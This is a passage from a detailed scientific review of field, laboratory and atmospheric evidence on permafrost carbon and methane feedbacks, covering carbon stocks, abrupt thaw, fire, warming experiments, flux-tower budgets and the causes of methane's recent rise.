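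Observational constraints can correct the centre of a range as well as its width. Constrained estimates of transient climate response, for example, exclude the most sensitive models. Such constraints allowed the IPCC to call its temperature ranges "very likely" in 2021, up from "likely" in 2013. But past temperatures contain little information about a process that has barely begun.

Combining several constraints also gives too narrow a range if their errors are positively correlated and this is ignored. Four equally good, independent estimates combined have half the uncertainty of one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a 90% range calculated as if they were independent covers only about 70% of outcomes.

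Expert elicitation, in which researchers systematically question individual specialists about probabilities, can put numbers on processes that models omit. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the IPCC could have used it for the long-term future of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommended that authors write down their own estimates before any group discussion, which reduces the pull towards a common view. But individual specialists can still be overconfident, and those who trained on the same models may share blind spots.

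Forecasters can build a range from past errors instead of relying on experts' opinions of their own accuracy. They collect old forecasts, measure how far each one missed, and apply the same spread to the new one. That spread includes errors nobody can explain, but the method needs many scored forecasts and a future that resembles the past. Energy forecasts come closer than climate projections to meeting the need for many scored forecasts. The method also cannot allow for a feedback that was too weak to affect earlier outcomes.

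## Field and laboratory evidence on thawing permafrost

Soil scientists have estimated how much carbon permafrost soils hold. Laboratory teams have thawed samples in sealed jars, and field teams have warmed patches of tundra and recorded the gases moving between land and air. Thaw clearly releases carbon dioxide and methane, but it is much less clear whether the permafrost region as a whole already loses more carbon than its plants take up.

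### The carbon in the ground

Northern permafrost soils hold between 1,460 and 1,600 PgC, according to *Permafrost and wildfire carbon emissions indicate need for additional action* (Schädel, Gasser and colleagues, 2026). The atmosphere holds about 900 PgC as carbon dioxide. Around two thirds of the soil carbon, 1,035 ± 150 PgC, is in the top three metres. Most of it comes from plant remains. Cold, wet soil slowed their decay for thousands of years, while accumulating peat, river mud, wind-blown silt and frost churning buried them.

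The three-metre figure comes from Hugelius, Strauss and colleagues (2014), in *Estimated stocks of circumpolar permafrost carbon with quantified uncertainty ranges*. They used soil profiles, which are pits or cores in which researchers have measured carbon layer by layer. They grouped the profiles by soil type, averaged the carbon per square metre in each group, and multiplied each average by the area soil maps assign to that type.

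There are 1,778 soil profiles for the top metre, but only 518 reach two metres and 351 reach three. The permafrost region covers about 17 million square kilometres, so there is roughly one three-metre profile for every 50,000 square kilometres. The profiles are also unevenly spread. The estimate for the third metre of frost-churned soils in mountains and uplands is based on three profiles.

Below three metres the data are sparser still.

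| Deposit | Carbon (PgC) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soils down to 3 m | 1,035 ± 150 | Soil profiles and regional soil maps |
| Deltas of large Arctic rivers, below 3 m | 91 ± 52 | Mapped area, average depth and sampled carbon content, with averages from other deltas filling gaps |
| Yedoma region, below 3 m | 181 ± 54 | 32 profiles from eroding river banks and coasts |

Yedoma is ice-rich silt that accumulated in Siberia and Alaska during the last ice age. The three figures add up to about 1,300 PgC. The newer total of 1,460 to 1,600 PgC includes the same amount in the top three metres, so all of the increase is in the deep deposits. Within two decades, estimates of the carbon in those deposits fell from 648 PgC in a 2009 inventory to 272 PgC, then rose to between 425 and 565 PgC.

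Hugelius and colleagues estimated that about 800 of the 1,300 PgC stays frozen all year, slightly less than the carbon in the atmosphere. The other 500 is in the active layer, the surface soil that thaws every summer, or in ground that never freezes. Comparing the whole stock with the atmosphere therefore overstates how much carbon thaw could newly expose.

The northern totals also leave out two carbon stores. One lies under the shallow Arctic seas, which flooded frozen land when the ice age ended. In 2020 Sayedeh Sara Sayedi and colleagues asked 25 permafrost researchers to estimate its size, and their estimates centred on 560 PgC of organic carbon, with a 90% range of 170 to 740. The other is in the high mountains of Asia. *Alpine permafrost could account for a quarter of thawed carbon* combines climate models with past temperatures reconstructed from Tibetan lake sediments, and estimates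 that about 85 PgC of alpine carbon would be vulnerable to thaw in a climate like that of three million years ago.

### From warming to gas

Thaw begins with heat moving down from the surface. Natali, Rogers and colleagues (2024) reported in *Arctic Terrestrial Carbon Cycling*, a chapter of that year's Arctic Report Card, that nine of 20 long-term sites in Alaska had record permafrost temperatures in 2024. The instruments are at least 15 metres down, where the seasons have little effect. Over four decades, the cold permafrost of northern Alaska has warmed by 0.3 to 0.7 °C per decade, and the warmer permafrost of the interior by 0.02 to 0.3 °C per decade.

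Permafrost in the interior may be thawing even though it is warming more slowly. When permafrost is close to 0 °C, incoming heat melts its ice, and its temperature barely changes until the ice is gone.

In gradual thaw, the active layer deepens slightly each year. Microbes in the newly thawed soil gain liquid water and begin to break down old plant matter. Where summer thaw reaches deeper than the next winter's frost, an unfrozen layer called a talik remains and decay continues all year. Thaw also releases nutrients, especially nitrogen, which help plants grow and take up carbon dioxide. The net effect on atmospheric carbon is the difference between what decay releases and what plants take up.

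In soil incubations, researchers isolate decay by sealing thawed samples in jars at a fixed temperature and measuring the gas released over weeks or years. In 2016 Christina Schädel and colleagues pooled 25 such studies and found that carbon release doubled for every 10 °C of warming (95% range 1.8 to 2.2 times). Soils with oxygen released 3.4 times as much carbon as soils without it.

Modellers use these decay rates directly. *A simplified, data-constrained approach to estimate the permafrost carbon–climate feedback* (Koven, Schuur and colleagues, 2015), for instance, combines them with maps of soil carbon and simulations of soil temperature. But the jars contain no living plants, so the experiments measure only carbon loss. They also cannot reproduce the water flow, snow cover and new plant litter that affect decay outdoors.

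### Why waterlogging matters

Oxygen diffuses through water about ten thousand times more slowly than through air. Microbes in drained soil have enough oxygen and release carbon dioxide. In waterlogged soil they use up the oxygen, and slower processes take over, some of which produce methane. Wet soil therefore loses less carbon, but part of that carbon leaves as methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide.

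A carbon atom released as methane has about 9.8 times the warming effect of one released as carbon dioxide over a century, and about 29 times over 20 years. If m is the share of carbon that leaves wet soil as methane, and dry soil loses 3.4 times as much carbon, all as carbon dioxide, then over a century

warming from wet soil / warming from dry soil = (1 + 8.8m) / 3.4

Wet and drained soils have the same warming effect over 100 years when methane makes up about 27% of the carbon released by the wet soil. Over 20 years, the threshold is 9%. In the studies pooled in 2016, the methane share was low, and drained soils had 2.3 times the warming effect of wet ones. Christian Knoblauch and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2018 after incubating Siberian samples for seven years. Once methane-producing microbes were established, the samples without oxygen gave off equal amounts of methane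 and carbon dioxide. The team calculated that wet soils would have about twice the warming effect of dry ones by 2100.

Differences in experiment length probably account for much of the disagreement. Methane producers can take years to multiply in newly thawed soil, so short incubations underestimate the methane share. Incubations can also overestimate how much methane reaches the air, because in the field bacteria consume methane as it rises through drier soil. Some methane bypasses these bacteria in bubbles or through hollow plant stems.

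For gradual thaw, Schädel and colleagues assume that 2.3% of the released carbon is methane, which raises the warming effect over a century by about a fifth.

Field experiments support the distinction between wet and dry ground. *Impact of Long-Term Drainage on Carbon Fluxes in the High-Latitude Permafrost Region* describes a site near Chersky in north-eastern Siberia where researchers drained part of a wet tundra with a ring-shaped ditch. Since 2013, two identical towers have recorded gas exchange there, one inside the ring and one on undisturbed ground. Fanny Kittler and colleagues reported in 2017 that drainage had reduced both methane emissions and carbon dioxide uptake. The comparison is imperfect because the towers sample different mixtures of the same vegetation and water surfaces. *Spatial Decomposition of Eddy Covariance Fluxes* presents a method for separating the contributions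 of these surfaces.

Clayton Elder and colleagues analysed data from a NASA infrared instrument flown over about 30,000 square kilometres of Alaska and north-western Canada. They found roughly two million methane hotspots, which were most common within 40 metres of standing water. The survey located high methane concentrations in summer but did not measure annual emissions.

Dry ground can also emit methane, so wetland maps are an incomplete guide to its sources. *Nitrogen Redox Controls on Greenhouse Gas Production in Yedoma Taliks* reports unexpectedly high methane emissions from taliks under Yedoma uplands in both summer and winter. Most earlier work on Yedoma examined thaw lakes or colder uplands where taliks had not yet formed.

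### Abrupt thaw

Gradual thaw moves down from the surface by centimetres. Abrupt thaw, or thermokarst, can expose metres of old soil within years. It requires excess ground ice, meaning more ice than would fit in the soil's pores once the ground thawed. When that ice melts, the ground loses volume and sinks or collapses.

The result depends on the terrain, and Schädel and colleagues follow earlier work in sorting dozens of processes into three groups:

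- In lowlands with mineral soil, the sunken ground often fills with water and becomes a thaw lake. The lake keeps warming the permafrost beneath it.
- In peatlands, raised frozen peat collapses into a bog or fen, a wetland with little oxygen below the surface.
- On hillsides, the soil slides or erodes. Whole sheets of the active layer can slip off, and a thaw slump can keep retreating uphill as its icy back wall melts.

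Lakes and wetlands favour methane production. In simulations by Schädel and colleagues, methane accounts for 75–88% of the warming effect of emissions from abrupt thaw. Individual abrupt-thaw features are typically tens to hundreds of metres across, far smaller than a grid cell in a global model, but they matter because each one thaws deep carbon quickly.

Permafrost collapse can also lead to new carbon storage. *The long-term fate of permafrost peatlands under rapid climate warming* reconstructs the history of several peatlands from plant and other remains in the peat. All had been drying until the late twentieth century, but two then quickly turned wet as the permafrost thawed and the peat domes collapsed. The proposed end point is a flooded fen, where new peat builds up rapidly while methane emissions probably rise. Whether such a site warms or cools the climate depends on the period considered,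 because the methane acts early and the stored carbon adds up slowly.

Researchers cannot yet say how much land will follow each course, mainly because they lack good maps of ground ice. A drill core shows the ice at only one point, and ice wedges can be absent a few metres away. Schädel and colleagues expect new satellite and mapping methods to help. For now, the researchers assume that abrupt thaw speeds up in step with gradual thaw, but they say its sensitivity to warming is poorly understood.

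### Fire and the loss of insulation

A thick layer of moss, litter and peat insulates the ground from summer heat. A fire that burns this layer away also blackens the surface, so the soil absorbs more sunlight and conducts more of the heat downwards. The active layer deepens for years until vegetation recovers. In some places a talik forms, and ice-rich ground may collapse.

Schädel and colleagues cite two regional studies in which fire sped up permafrost thaw. In northern Alaska, burned land had nine times as much thermokarst formation per unit of area and year as unburned land. In the boreal peatlands of western Canada, thaw bogs expanded almost three times as fast after fire. Neither ratio applies to the whole Arctic, because the effect depends on how much ground ice is present and how deeply the fire burned. A large increase on a small burned area can also add less thaw than a modest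 increase across the remaining unburned land.

Fire also releases carbon directly. As much as 80–90% of the carbon from fires in northern forests and tundra comes from below the surface. Global models usually include only the burning of plants and litter, so they underestimate fire emissions in these regions by about a factor of ten. Natali and colleagues estimate that fires in the permafrost region have released an average of 207 teragrams of carbon (TgC) a year since 2003. One TgC is a million tonnes of carbon, or a thousandth of a PgC. Emissions reached 478 TgC in 2023, including 381 TgC from fires in Canada.

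Satellite records of fire emissions are too short, and fires vary too much from year to year, to show a trend across the whole region. Longer records from Alaska and Canada do show a trend, and the area burned there in 2004–2023 was 62% above the 1971–1990 average. *The Arctic is becoming greener and more fire-prone* (2026), a press release from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado Boulder, reports large fire years in the Canadian Arctic every year from 2023 to 2026. Thaw may in turn promote fire. *Permafrost thaw has enlarged the burned area proportion from naturally-ignited wildfires* cites studies in which thaw increased the amount of fuel and made it easier to burn.

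Forests and tundra reabsorb much of the carbon released by fires as they regrow over several decades. Fires add carbon to the air in the long run if they recur before the plants regrow, or if they burn peat that took centuries to accumulate.

### Warming experiments

Field teams warm plots of tundra to see whether plants or microbes respond more strongly. They usually use an open-top chamber, a ring of transparent panels that works like a small greenhouse and warms the air inside by up to about 2 °C.

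*Climate-carbon feedback tradeoff between Arctic and alpine permafrost under warming*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, combines results from experiments that warmed permafrost by about 2 °C. It covers carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that soil microbes make from nitrogen. In the Arctic, warming increased the land's uptake of greenhouse gases and lowered their combined warming effect by 10%. In alpine permafrost, warming reduced the uptake and raised the combined effect by 13%.

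The difference came mainly from soil moisture. Alpine soils dried out and their plants took up less carbon dioxide, although the drier soil also absorbed more methane. Arctic soils stayed relatively wet, so they took up more carbon dioxide and emitted more methane. The study's conclusion is that keeping further warming in permafrost regions below 2 °C can avoid a feedback that adds to warming.

Those 2 °C are local, and the north warms faster than the world as a whole. Schädel and colleagues equate 1.5 °C of global warming with more than 3 °C in the northern permafrost region. If the region warms twice as fast as the globe, a rise in global warming from today's 1.37 °C to 2 °C would warm it by another 1.3 °C, which is within the range of the experiments. Mika Rantanen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the Arctic had warmed nearly four times as fast as the globe since 1979. At that rate,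 the region would warm by another 2.5 °C, more than the experiments tested.

A more serious limitation is that the pooled measurements come from the growing season and leave out the months when plants are dormant but microbes are still active. The chambers also warm the air more than the deep soil, and plots a metre or two wide don't capture the effects of fire or of ground collapsing to form lakes. The study is good evidence that moderate warming helps Arctic plants in summer, but weak evidence about the yearly carbon balance.

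Other experiments gave less favourable results. *Permafrost response to temperature rise in carbon and nutrient cycling* (2021), which also pools warming studies from Arctic and alpine sites, found that warming increased carbon loss through respiration more than carbon uptake, especially at dry sites with shrubs. On the Tibetan Plateau, *Permafrost tipping point triggered by warming-driven loss of old carbon* found that under less than 2 °C of warming, respiration increased by one to 16 times as much as photosynthesis did. At 2 to 4 °C of warming, photosynthesis fell steeply and deep carbon made up 59% of growing-season respiration. The Tibetan results agree with the alpine half of the *Science Advances* study but provide little evidence about the wetter Arctic.

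Experiments that last only a few years can also mislead by missing slower changes. *Alaskan carbon-climate feedbacks will be weaker than inferred from short-term experiments* used an ecosystem model that reproduced the observed effects of short-term warming at four Alaskan sites. When run for many decades, the model showed that slower changes, such as shrubs spreading as nutrients became available, partly offset the carbon lost from the soil. The result depends on how the model treats plants, and it does not include abrupt thaw, which would increase carbon loss.

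### Towers and the missing winter

Flux towers measure the exchange of gases between land and air without disturbing the ground. Instruments a few metres up record the air's vertical movement and gas content many times a second. If rising air contains more carbon dioxide than sinking air, the land is a source. This technique, called eddy covariance, measures the net exchange over an area of a few hectares or more, day and night.

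Natali and colleagues reported results from 13 towers in North America and Europe for the year to August 2024. Negative numbers in the table mean the land took up carbon.

| Type of site | Towers | Carbon dioxide (grams of carbon per square metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Boreal forest | 3 | −17 |
| Tundra | 6 | −19 |
| Wetland | 4 | +46 |

Six of the towers also measured methane, and their sites emitted an average of 7 grams of carbon per square metre as methane. Over a century, that causes the same warming as 69 grams of carbon released as carbon dioxide, several times the uptake of the forest and tundra sites. But three of the six sites were wetlands, so the average overstates emissions from ordinary tundra. Natali and colleagues warn that the sites do not represent their biomes. Larger compilations, for example, show wetlands taking up carbon dioxide on average.

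Individual towers have between six and 17 years of data, too little to separate a trend from natural swings. *Decadal increases in carbon uptake offset by respiratory losses* (See et al., 2024) therefore combines 672 estimates of summer carbon exchange from 181 ecosystems, but only 302 estimates for whole years, from 70 ecosystems. Winter measurements are scarce because the sites are remote and dark, and ice disables instruments.

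Summer carbon uptake increased about equally in ecosystems with and without permafrost, but annual uptake increased only in those without it. In permafrost ecosystems, extra losses outside the growing season cancelled the summer gain. This is the best available explanation of why a greener Arctic may not store more carbon, and it weakens any conclusion drawn from summer measurements alone.

In 2015 Donatella Zona and colleagues found that at least half of the yearly methane emissions at their Alaskan tundra sites came between September and May. The soil there freezes from above and below in autumn, and a layer in between can stay near 0 °C for weeks while microbes keep producing methane.

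### Has the tundra become a source?

Virkkala and colleagues (2025), in *Wildfires offset the increasing but spatially heterogeneous Arctic–boreal CO2 uptake*, estimated regional CO2 exchange by training a machine-learning model on fluxes measured at scattered towers. The model relates exchange to temperature, vegetation and soil, and uses those relationships to estimate fluxes in places without instruments. Hugelius, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Permafrost region greenhouse gas budgets suggest a weak CO2 sink*, compared estimates built up from ground-level data with atmospheric inversions like those Ciais and colleagues used. Both studies covered roughly 2000 to 2020.

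| Area and method | Net carbon dioxide exchange (TgC a year) |
|---|---|
| Arctic and boreal lands, without fire | −548 ± 140 |
| Arctic and boreal lands, with fire | −319 ± 140 |
| Permafrost region, with fire | −24 ± 123 |
| Permafrost region's natural ecosystems, built up from the ground | −29 (−709 to +455) |
| Permafrost region's natural ecosystems, from inversions | −587 (−862 to −312) |

The wider region's uptake grew by a statistically significant 14 TgC a year excluding fire emissions, but the trend was no longer significant once they were included. The permafrost region was close to neutral. If its ± 123 TgC is a standard deviation and the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 42% chance that the region was a net source. Either way the amount is small, since 123 TgC is about 1% of annual human emissions of carbon dioxide.

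The carbon balance varies widely across the Arctic and boreal region. Virkkala and colleagues found that more than 30% of the area released more carbon dioxide than it absorbed, even without counting emissions from fires. The forests still take up carbon, while the tundra appears to have become a small source.

Scientists differ in how confident they are that the tundra has become a carbon source. Natali and colleagues stated in the Arctic Report Card that it has, once fire is included. Virkkala and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Report Card chapter, wrote in a journal article only that tundra regions "may have already started" to act as sources on average. The second wording fits the evidence better because there are so few winter measurements. The six tundra tower sites that took up carbon in 2024 do not contradict it, because their figures exclude fire and six sites cannot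 represent a whole biome.

The headline of AFP's news report *Arctic is emitting more carbon than it absorbs* (2024) applied a finding about tundra to the whole Arctic. The chapter it was based on described the permafrost region, including its forests, as neutral for carbon dioxide.

Tundra plants are responding strongly to the warmth. Thoman, Moon and Druckenmiller (2026), in *Arctic Report Card 2026*, report that tundra greenness reached the highest level in its 27-year satellite record. But greenness measures leaf cover, not stored carbon. According to *After millennia of being a CO₂ sink*, a news account of the work by Virkkala and colleagues, 49% of the Arctic and boreal region became greener, but only 12% of the greener area showed rising annual uptake of carbon dioxide. The most recent Report Card chapter on carbon exchange is from 2024.

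Methane changes the region's overall greenhouse gas balance. The permafrost region emits 15 TgC of methane a year according to inversions and 38 according to ground-based estimates. When this methane is converted to its warming equivalent over 100 years and added to the carbon dioxide figures, the region's natural ecosystems are equivalent to a source of about 340 TgC of carbon dioxide a year in the ground-based estimates and a sink of about 440 in the inversions. Hugelius and colleagues, who also counted nitrous oxide, could not fully reconcile the two methods. Their combined result is indistinguishable from neutral over 100 years and a net source of warming over 20.

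Neither method is clearly better. Ground-based estimates depend on the measured sites being typical, and they can count the same small ponds twice, as lakes and as wetlands. Inversions include every source in an area, but there are few northern stations, and errors in the simulated winds cause errors in the emissions estimates. *Arctic Report Card 2025* (Druckenmiller, Thoman and Moon, eds., 2025) warned that gaps in the Arctic observing network already limit what scientists can track.

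Flux towers also do not measure carbon that leaves in water. Thawed soil loses dissolved carbon and particles to streams, which carry them to lakes and the sea. Along the way, microbes turn some of this carbon into carbon dioxide and methane, and some settles into new sediment. A site can therefore appear to be holding its carbon while losing it downstream. This is most likely at hillside slumps, which can send large amounts of old soil into a river within a few summers.

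## Atmospheric and ice-core evidence on methane

A large methane release anywhere raises concentrations everywhere within a year or two, because winds mix the gas around the globe. Measurements of the air can therefore reveal a release that soil samples and flux towers miss. But the air also holds methane from cattle, rice fields, landfills and gas wells, which makes the source of a rise hard to identify. Regular global measurements began in 1983, and air bubbles in ice cores extend the record back 800,000 years.

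### A gas that lasts about a decade

More than 90% of methane leaves the atmosphere by reacting with the hydroxyl radical (OH), according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's article *A New Look at Methane's Rise Shows Why Atmospheric Chemistry Matters* (2026). OH is a short-lived molecule that forms when sunlight acts on ozone in moist air. It turns methane into carbon dioxide and water. Methane's average lifetime is about nine years, but an extra tonne lasts about twelve, because added methane uses up OH and so slows its own removal.

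According to the IPCC's 2021 report, a tonne of methane from a wetland traps about 80 times as much energy as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, and 27 times as much over 100 years. The ratio falls because almost all the methane is gone after a few decades, while much of the carbon dioxide remains. The ratios are slightly higher for methane from fossil fuels, because it breaks down into carbon dioxide whose carbon had been stored underground.

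Forster and colleagues estimate that methane now causes 0.57 watts per square metre of radiative forcing. That is about 16% of the forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases. This excludes the effects of the ozone and stratospheric water vapour that methane helps to form. The IPCC's 2021 report included them and put the effect of all methane emissions since 1750 at about 1.2 watts per square metre.

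The short lifetime also makes a steady source of methane behave differently from a steady source of carbon dioxide. If emissions rise by a fixed amount and stay there, the concentration climbs until removal catches up:

extra methane in the air = extra emissions per year × lifetime

An additional 10 million tonnes of methane a year would eventually raise the amount in the air by 120 million tonnes, or about 44 parts per billion (ppb), since 1 ppb equals about 2.75 million tonnes. Nearly two thirds of that increase would occur in the first twelve years, and after a few decades the concentration would stop rising. A source of 270 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which is equivalent on the 100-year measure, would keep raising the carbon dioxide concentration for as long as it lasted.

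A constant methane leak from thawing ground would therefore cause warming that mostly levels off. Methane emissions must keep growing to cause continued warming, and the temperature can fall if they shrink.

### The record

Methane stood at 729 ppb in 1750, according to Down To Earth's *2025 among three warmest years on record, warns WMO*. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) describes the 2024 level as the highest in 800,000 years. The WMO's 2024 figure of 1,942 ppb is higher than the 1,936 ppb that Forster and colleagues give for 2025 because it comes from a different set of stations, so only changes within one network are meaningful.

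NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Methane (CH4)* gives the growth for each calendar year, with the seasonal cycle removed. The table shows the average of those figures for each period.

| Period | Average growth (ppb a year) |
|---|---|
| 1984–1989 | 11.9 |
| 1990–1998 | 6.8 |
| 1999–2006 | 0.7 |
| 2007–2013 | 5.7 |
| 2014–2019 | 9.2 |
| 2020–2022 | 15.2 |
| 2023–2025 | 7.3 |

Methane growth slowed through the 1990s and almost stopped from 1999 to 2006. Edward Dlugokencky and colleagues suggested in 1998 that methane was approaching a steady state, as the formula above predicts if emissions and OH stay constant. Others have attributed the slowdown to falling emissions from the former Soviet gas industry, or to a rise in OH.

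The scenarios of the time did not include a plateau in methane. Hansen's 1988 scenarios assumed too much methane, and so did the main scenarios in the IPCC's 2001 report, which put it at about 1,830 to 1,870 ppb in 2010. The measured level that year was about 1,800 ppb.

A later scenario, RCP2.6, erred in the opposite direction. This low-emission path in the IPCC's 2013 report had methane falling to about 1,730 ppb by 2020, but the actual concentration was about 1,880 ppb. Both errors were in the assumed path, but the second matters for the 2 °C limit because RCP2.6 was the path that would probably have kept warming below it.

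Atmospheric methane grew by 17.7 ppb in 2021, the most in NOAA's record. In 2025 it grew by 5.85 ± 0.59 ppb, the least since 2013. Data for 2026 are still partial. The global average in February was 1,940.5 ppb, 6.7 ppb above February 2025, but NOAA warns that its first monthly values are typically too high, by up to 7.6 ppb. ICOS, a European network of measuring stations, reports in *Growth of methane in Europe’s atmosphere slowed sharply in 2025* that methane over Europe rose at a third of the previous decade's pace, both in 2025 and over the latest twelve months.

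### Carbon isotopes

About 35% of methane emissions come from natural sources, mainly wetlands, and 65% from human activity, according to Shetty (2026) in *Ever-Rising Greenhouse Gas Levels Are Driving Global Heat*, a report on the WMO's latest greenhouse gas bulletin. Scientists distinguish the sources partly by their carbon isotopes. About 1% of carbon atoms are carbon-13, which is slightly heavier than the common carbon-12. Scientists report this proportion as δ¹³C, its difference from a standard in parts per thousand (‰). Microbes use carbon-12 more readily, so their methane has a δ¹³C of about −62‰, compared with typical values of −44‰ for fossil fuels and −22‰ for fires.

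Suppose that the world emits 600 million tonnes a year, of which microbes in wetlands, cattle, rice fields and waste supply 400, fossil fuels 150 and fires 50. The average is then

(400 × −62 + 150 × −44 + 50 × −22) / 600 = −54.2‰

The δ13C of methane in the air is about 6 or 7‰ higher than the average of its sources, because OH reacts faster with the lighter methane molecules and leaves more of the heavier ones behind.

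An extra 20 million tonnes of methane a year would lower the average δ13C of emissions to −54.4‰ if it all came from microbes, or raise it to −53.8‰ if it all came from fossil fuels. The δ13C of methane in the air rose for most of two centuries but has fallen by roughly 0.5‰ since about 2007, which points to microbes.

One weakness of the inference is that several mixtures of sources can produce the same average. If microbial emissions rose by 14 million tonnes and fossil emissions by 11 million, while fire emissions fell by 5 million, the result would again be −54.4‰, although fossil fuels would account for a large part of the increase. In the study that NOAA describes, Jian He, Vaishali Naik and Larry Horowitz found this kind of mixture after 2006, with more methane from farming, waste and energy and less from tropical fires.

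The second weakness is more serious for detecting a climate feedback. Wetlands and cattle both produce microbial methane with overlapping δ¹³C values, so a falling average could result from either warming wetlands or growing herds.

### Inversions and the hydroxyl radical

The location of methane emissions helps identify their source when isotopes cannot. A rise in methane over the flooded plains of South Sudan, for example, is more likely to come from wetlands than from coal mines. Researchers estimate where emissions occur with atmospheric inversions, which adjust a map of estimated emissions until the concentrations it implies match the measured ones.

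Inversions also need an estimate of how fast OH is removing methane, and nobody can measure global OH directly. Each OH molecule lasts a fraction of a second, and the amount varies with sunlight, humidity and pollution. Researchers either infer it from other gases that OH destroys or simulate it with chemistry models.

Small errors in estimates of OH matter because so much methane passes through the atmosphere. The air holds about 5,300 million tonnes and loses almost 600 million a year, so a 1% drop in OH leaves about 5 million more tonnes, or 2 ppb, in the air each year. Atmospheric methane rose 8 ppb more in 2021 than in 2019. Either 22 million tonnes of extra emissions or a fall of about 4% in OH could explain the difference.

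He and his co-authors let OH vary in their model instead of fixing it in advance. OH rose from the 1980s onwards, so methane emissions after 2006 must have grown even faster than the concentration suggests. Naik said that there was "no single 'correct' answer yet". The simulation ended in 2017, so it does not cover the surge.

### Why methane surged after 2019

Lin, Peng and colleagues used inversions to estimate that global methane emissions were 20.3 ± 9.9 million tonnes above the 2019 level in 2020 and 24.8 ± 3.1 million tonnes above it in 2021. In *Why methane surged in the atmosphere during the early 2020s*, Ciais, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined three inversion systems with estimates of how OH had changed. They instead attributed 83% of the year-to-year variation in methane growth to the decline in OH in 2020–2021 and its later recovery. Covid lockdowns had cut emissions of nitrogen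 oxides, which help to form OH.

Wetlands and inland waters explained the rest. Their emissions were 8.6 ± 2.6 million tonnes a year higher in 2020–2022 than in 2019, then fell by 9.9 ± 3.3 million between 2022 and 2023. A long La Niña brought heavy rain to tropical Africa and Southeast Asia, then El Niño brought drought to South America in 2023. Fossil fuels and forest fires played only a minor part, according to *Methane increased at an unprecedented rate in the early 2020s*, from LSCE, the French institute that led the work.

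The split between OH and emissions is less certain than the 83% figure implies. Ciais and colleagues also report that global emissions rose by 22 million tonnes between 2019 and 2020, which would be enough by itself to explain that year's faster growth. In some satellite inversions, wetlands account for much more of the surge, with emissions from African wetlands alone rising by 11 to 17 million tonnes in 2020.

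Euan Nisbet, a British methane researcher, interprets the surge as an early sign of feedback. He told Atkinson in *It's telling us there's something big going on* that "the big biological sources are turning on". The slowdown since 2022 makes it harder to attribute the whole surge to feedback, because a source that responded only to warming would not have weakened while the world stayed near record heat. Rainfall and OH can reverse within a year or two, and both did.

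### How much of the rise is a feedback

The best evidence on the longer trend is *Ensemble estimates of global wetland methane emissions over 2000–2020* (Zhang, Poulter and colleagues, 2025), which uses 16 wetland models to estimate that wetland emissions were 6–7 million tonnes a year higher in 2010–2019 than in 2000–2009. Tropical wetlands contributed about 3.7 million tonnes of the increase, temperate wetlands 1.8–2.4 million and Arctic wetlands 0.6–0.8 million.

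Between the two decades, the average methane concentration rose by about 50 ppb and its annual growth by about 5 ppb. If OH stayed constant, total emissions must have risen by about 30 million tonnes a year, so wetlands supplied a little over a fifth of the increase. If OH increased, as He and colleagues found, total emissions rose by more and the wetlands' share was smaller.

Warming caused only part of the wetland increase. Four of the models were rerun over the period with one influence at a time held at its earlier level. On average, higher temperatures added 3.2 million tonnes, about a tenth of the total rise in emissions. Changes in rainfall added 1.8 million and faster plant growth from extra carbon dioxide added 1.4 million.

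Other estimates are higher and lower:

- *Recent intensification of wetland methane feedback* used a single model and found that wetland emissions grew by 1.3–1.4 million tonnes a year, every year, from 2000 to 2021. The same model had averaged only 0.9 million under RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions. The 16 models averaged 0.6 ± 0.3 million, so the finding that wetlands are outpacing a high-warming scenario depends on the choice of model.
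- Li, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learning-based estimates of global natural vegetated wetland methane emissions (2000–2025)*, trained a statistical model on 35 earlier estimates and extended them to 2025. Global emissions in 2021–2025 were not significantly higher than in 2000–2020. Northern emissions rose by about 1.1 million tonnes a year, and a fall in the tropics offset most of that.

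The second result carries over the errors in the estimates it is based on. Those errors are largest in the tropics, where clouds hide flooded land from satellites and few towers measure methane. For example, the 16 models show almost no change in Africa in 2020, when satellite inversions showed a large rise. Ciais and colleagues also found that wetland models had underestimated the increase of 2020–2022. The true feedback could therefore be larger than 3 million tonnes, but the models' estimates differ too much to set an upper limit.

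The extra methane that wetlands emit as the climate warms has caused little warming so far. Zhang and colleagues estimate that wetlands emit an extra 4.6 million tonnes of methane a year for each degree of warming, though the models range from 0.4 to 9.0 million tonnes. By the steady-source formula, an extra 4.6 million tonnes a year would raise atmospheric methane by 20 ppb. Even if the forcing from that increase is doubled to allow for ozone and water vapour, it would add less than 1% to each degree of warming.

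Future increases may be larger. Zhang and colleagues cite projections in which annual wetland emissions rise 15–30% by 2050, an increase of roughly 24 to 47 million tonnes. If sustained, that increase would eventually add about 0.04 to 0.08 °C of warming, on the same assumptions and with a transient climate response of 1.8 °C. It would also offset 25–40% of countries' pledged cuts in methane emissions from human activity. The projections cover wetlands with vegetation but exclude lakes, so they miss much of the methane from abrupt thaw on land.

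### The 50-billion-tonne scenario

The East Siberian Arctic Shelf is a far more alarming possible source of methane. It is part of the permafrost that the sea flooded when the last ice age ended. The water was more than 10 °C warmer than the air that had frozen the ground, and the ground has been thawing since. The shelf may trap methane as gas and as hydrate, an ice-like solid of water and methane that is stable only at low temperature and high pressure. In a 2008 conference abstract, Natalia Shakhova, Igor Semiletov and colleagues wrote that an abrupt release of up to 50 billion tonnes of methane was highly possible at any time.

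Gail Whiteman, Chris Hope and Peter Wadhams used that figure in a scenario published in *Nature* in 2013. They assumed that the 50 billion tonnes would escape between 2015 and 2025, and calculated that this would cause 60 trillion dollars in added damage and make the world pass 2 °C of warming 15 to 35 years sooner. They also considered a slower release over 50 years. The scenario fitted Wadhams's forecast of an early end to summer sea ice, since open water would let the seabed warm.

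Fifty billion tonnes of methane released evenly over ten years would have raised the atmospheric concentration by about 12,000 ppb by 2025, after allowing for removal by OH. The actual rise from all sources was 110 ppb between the start of 2015 and the end of 2025. The slower version of the scenario is also inconsistent with the observed rise. It requires a billion tonnes a year, more than all present sources combined, which would have raised the concentration by over 300 ppb in the first year.

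### Ship measurements and the defenders' case

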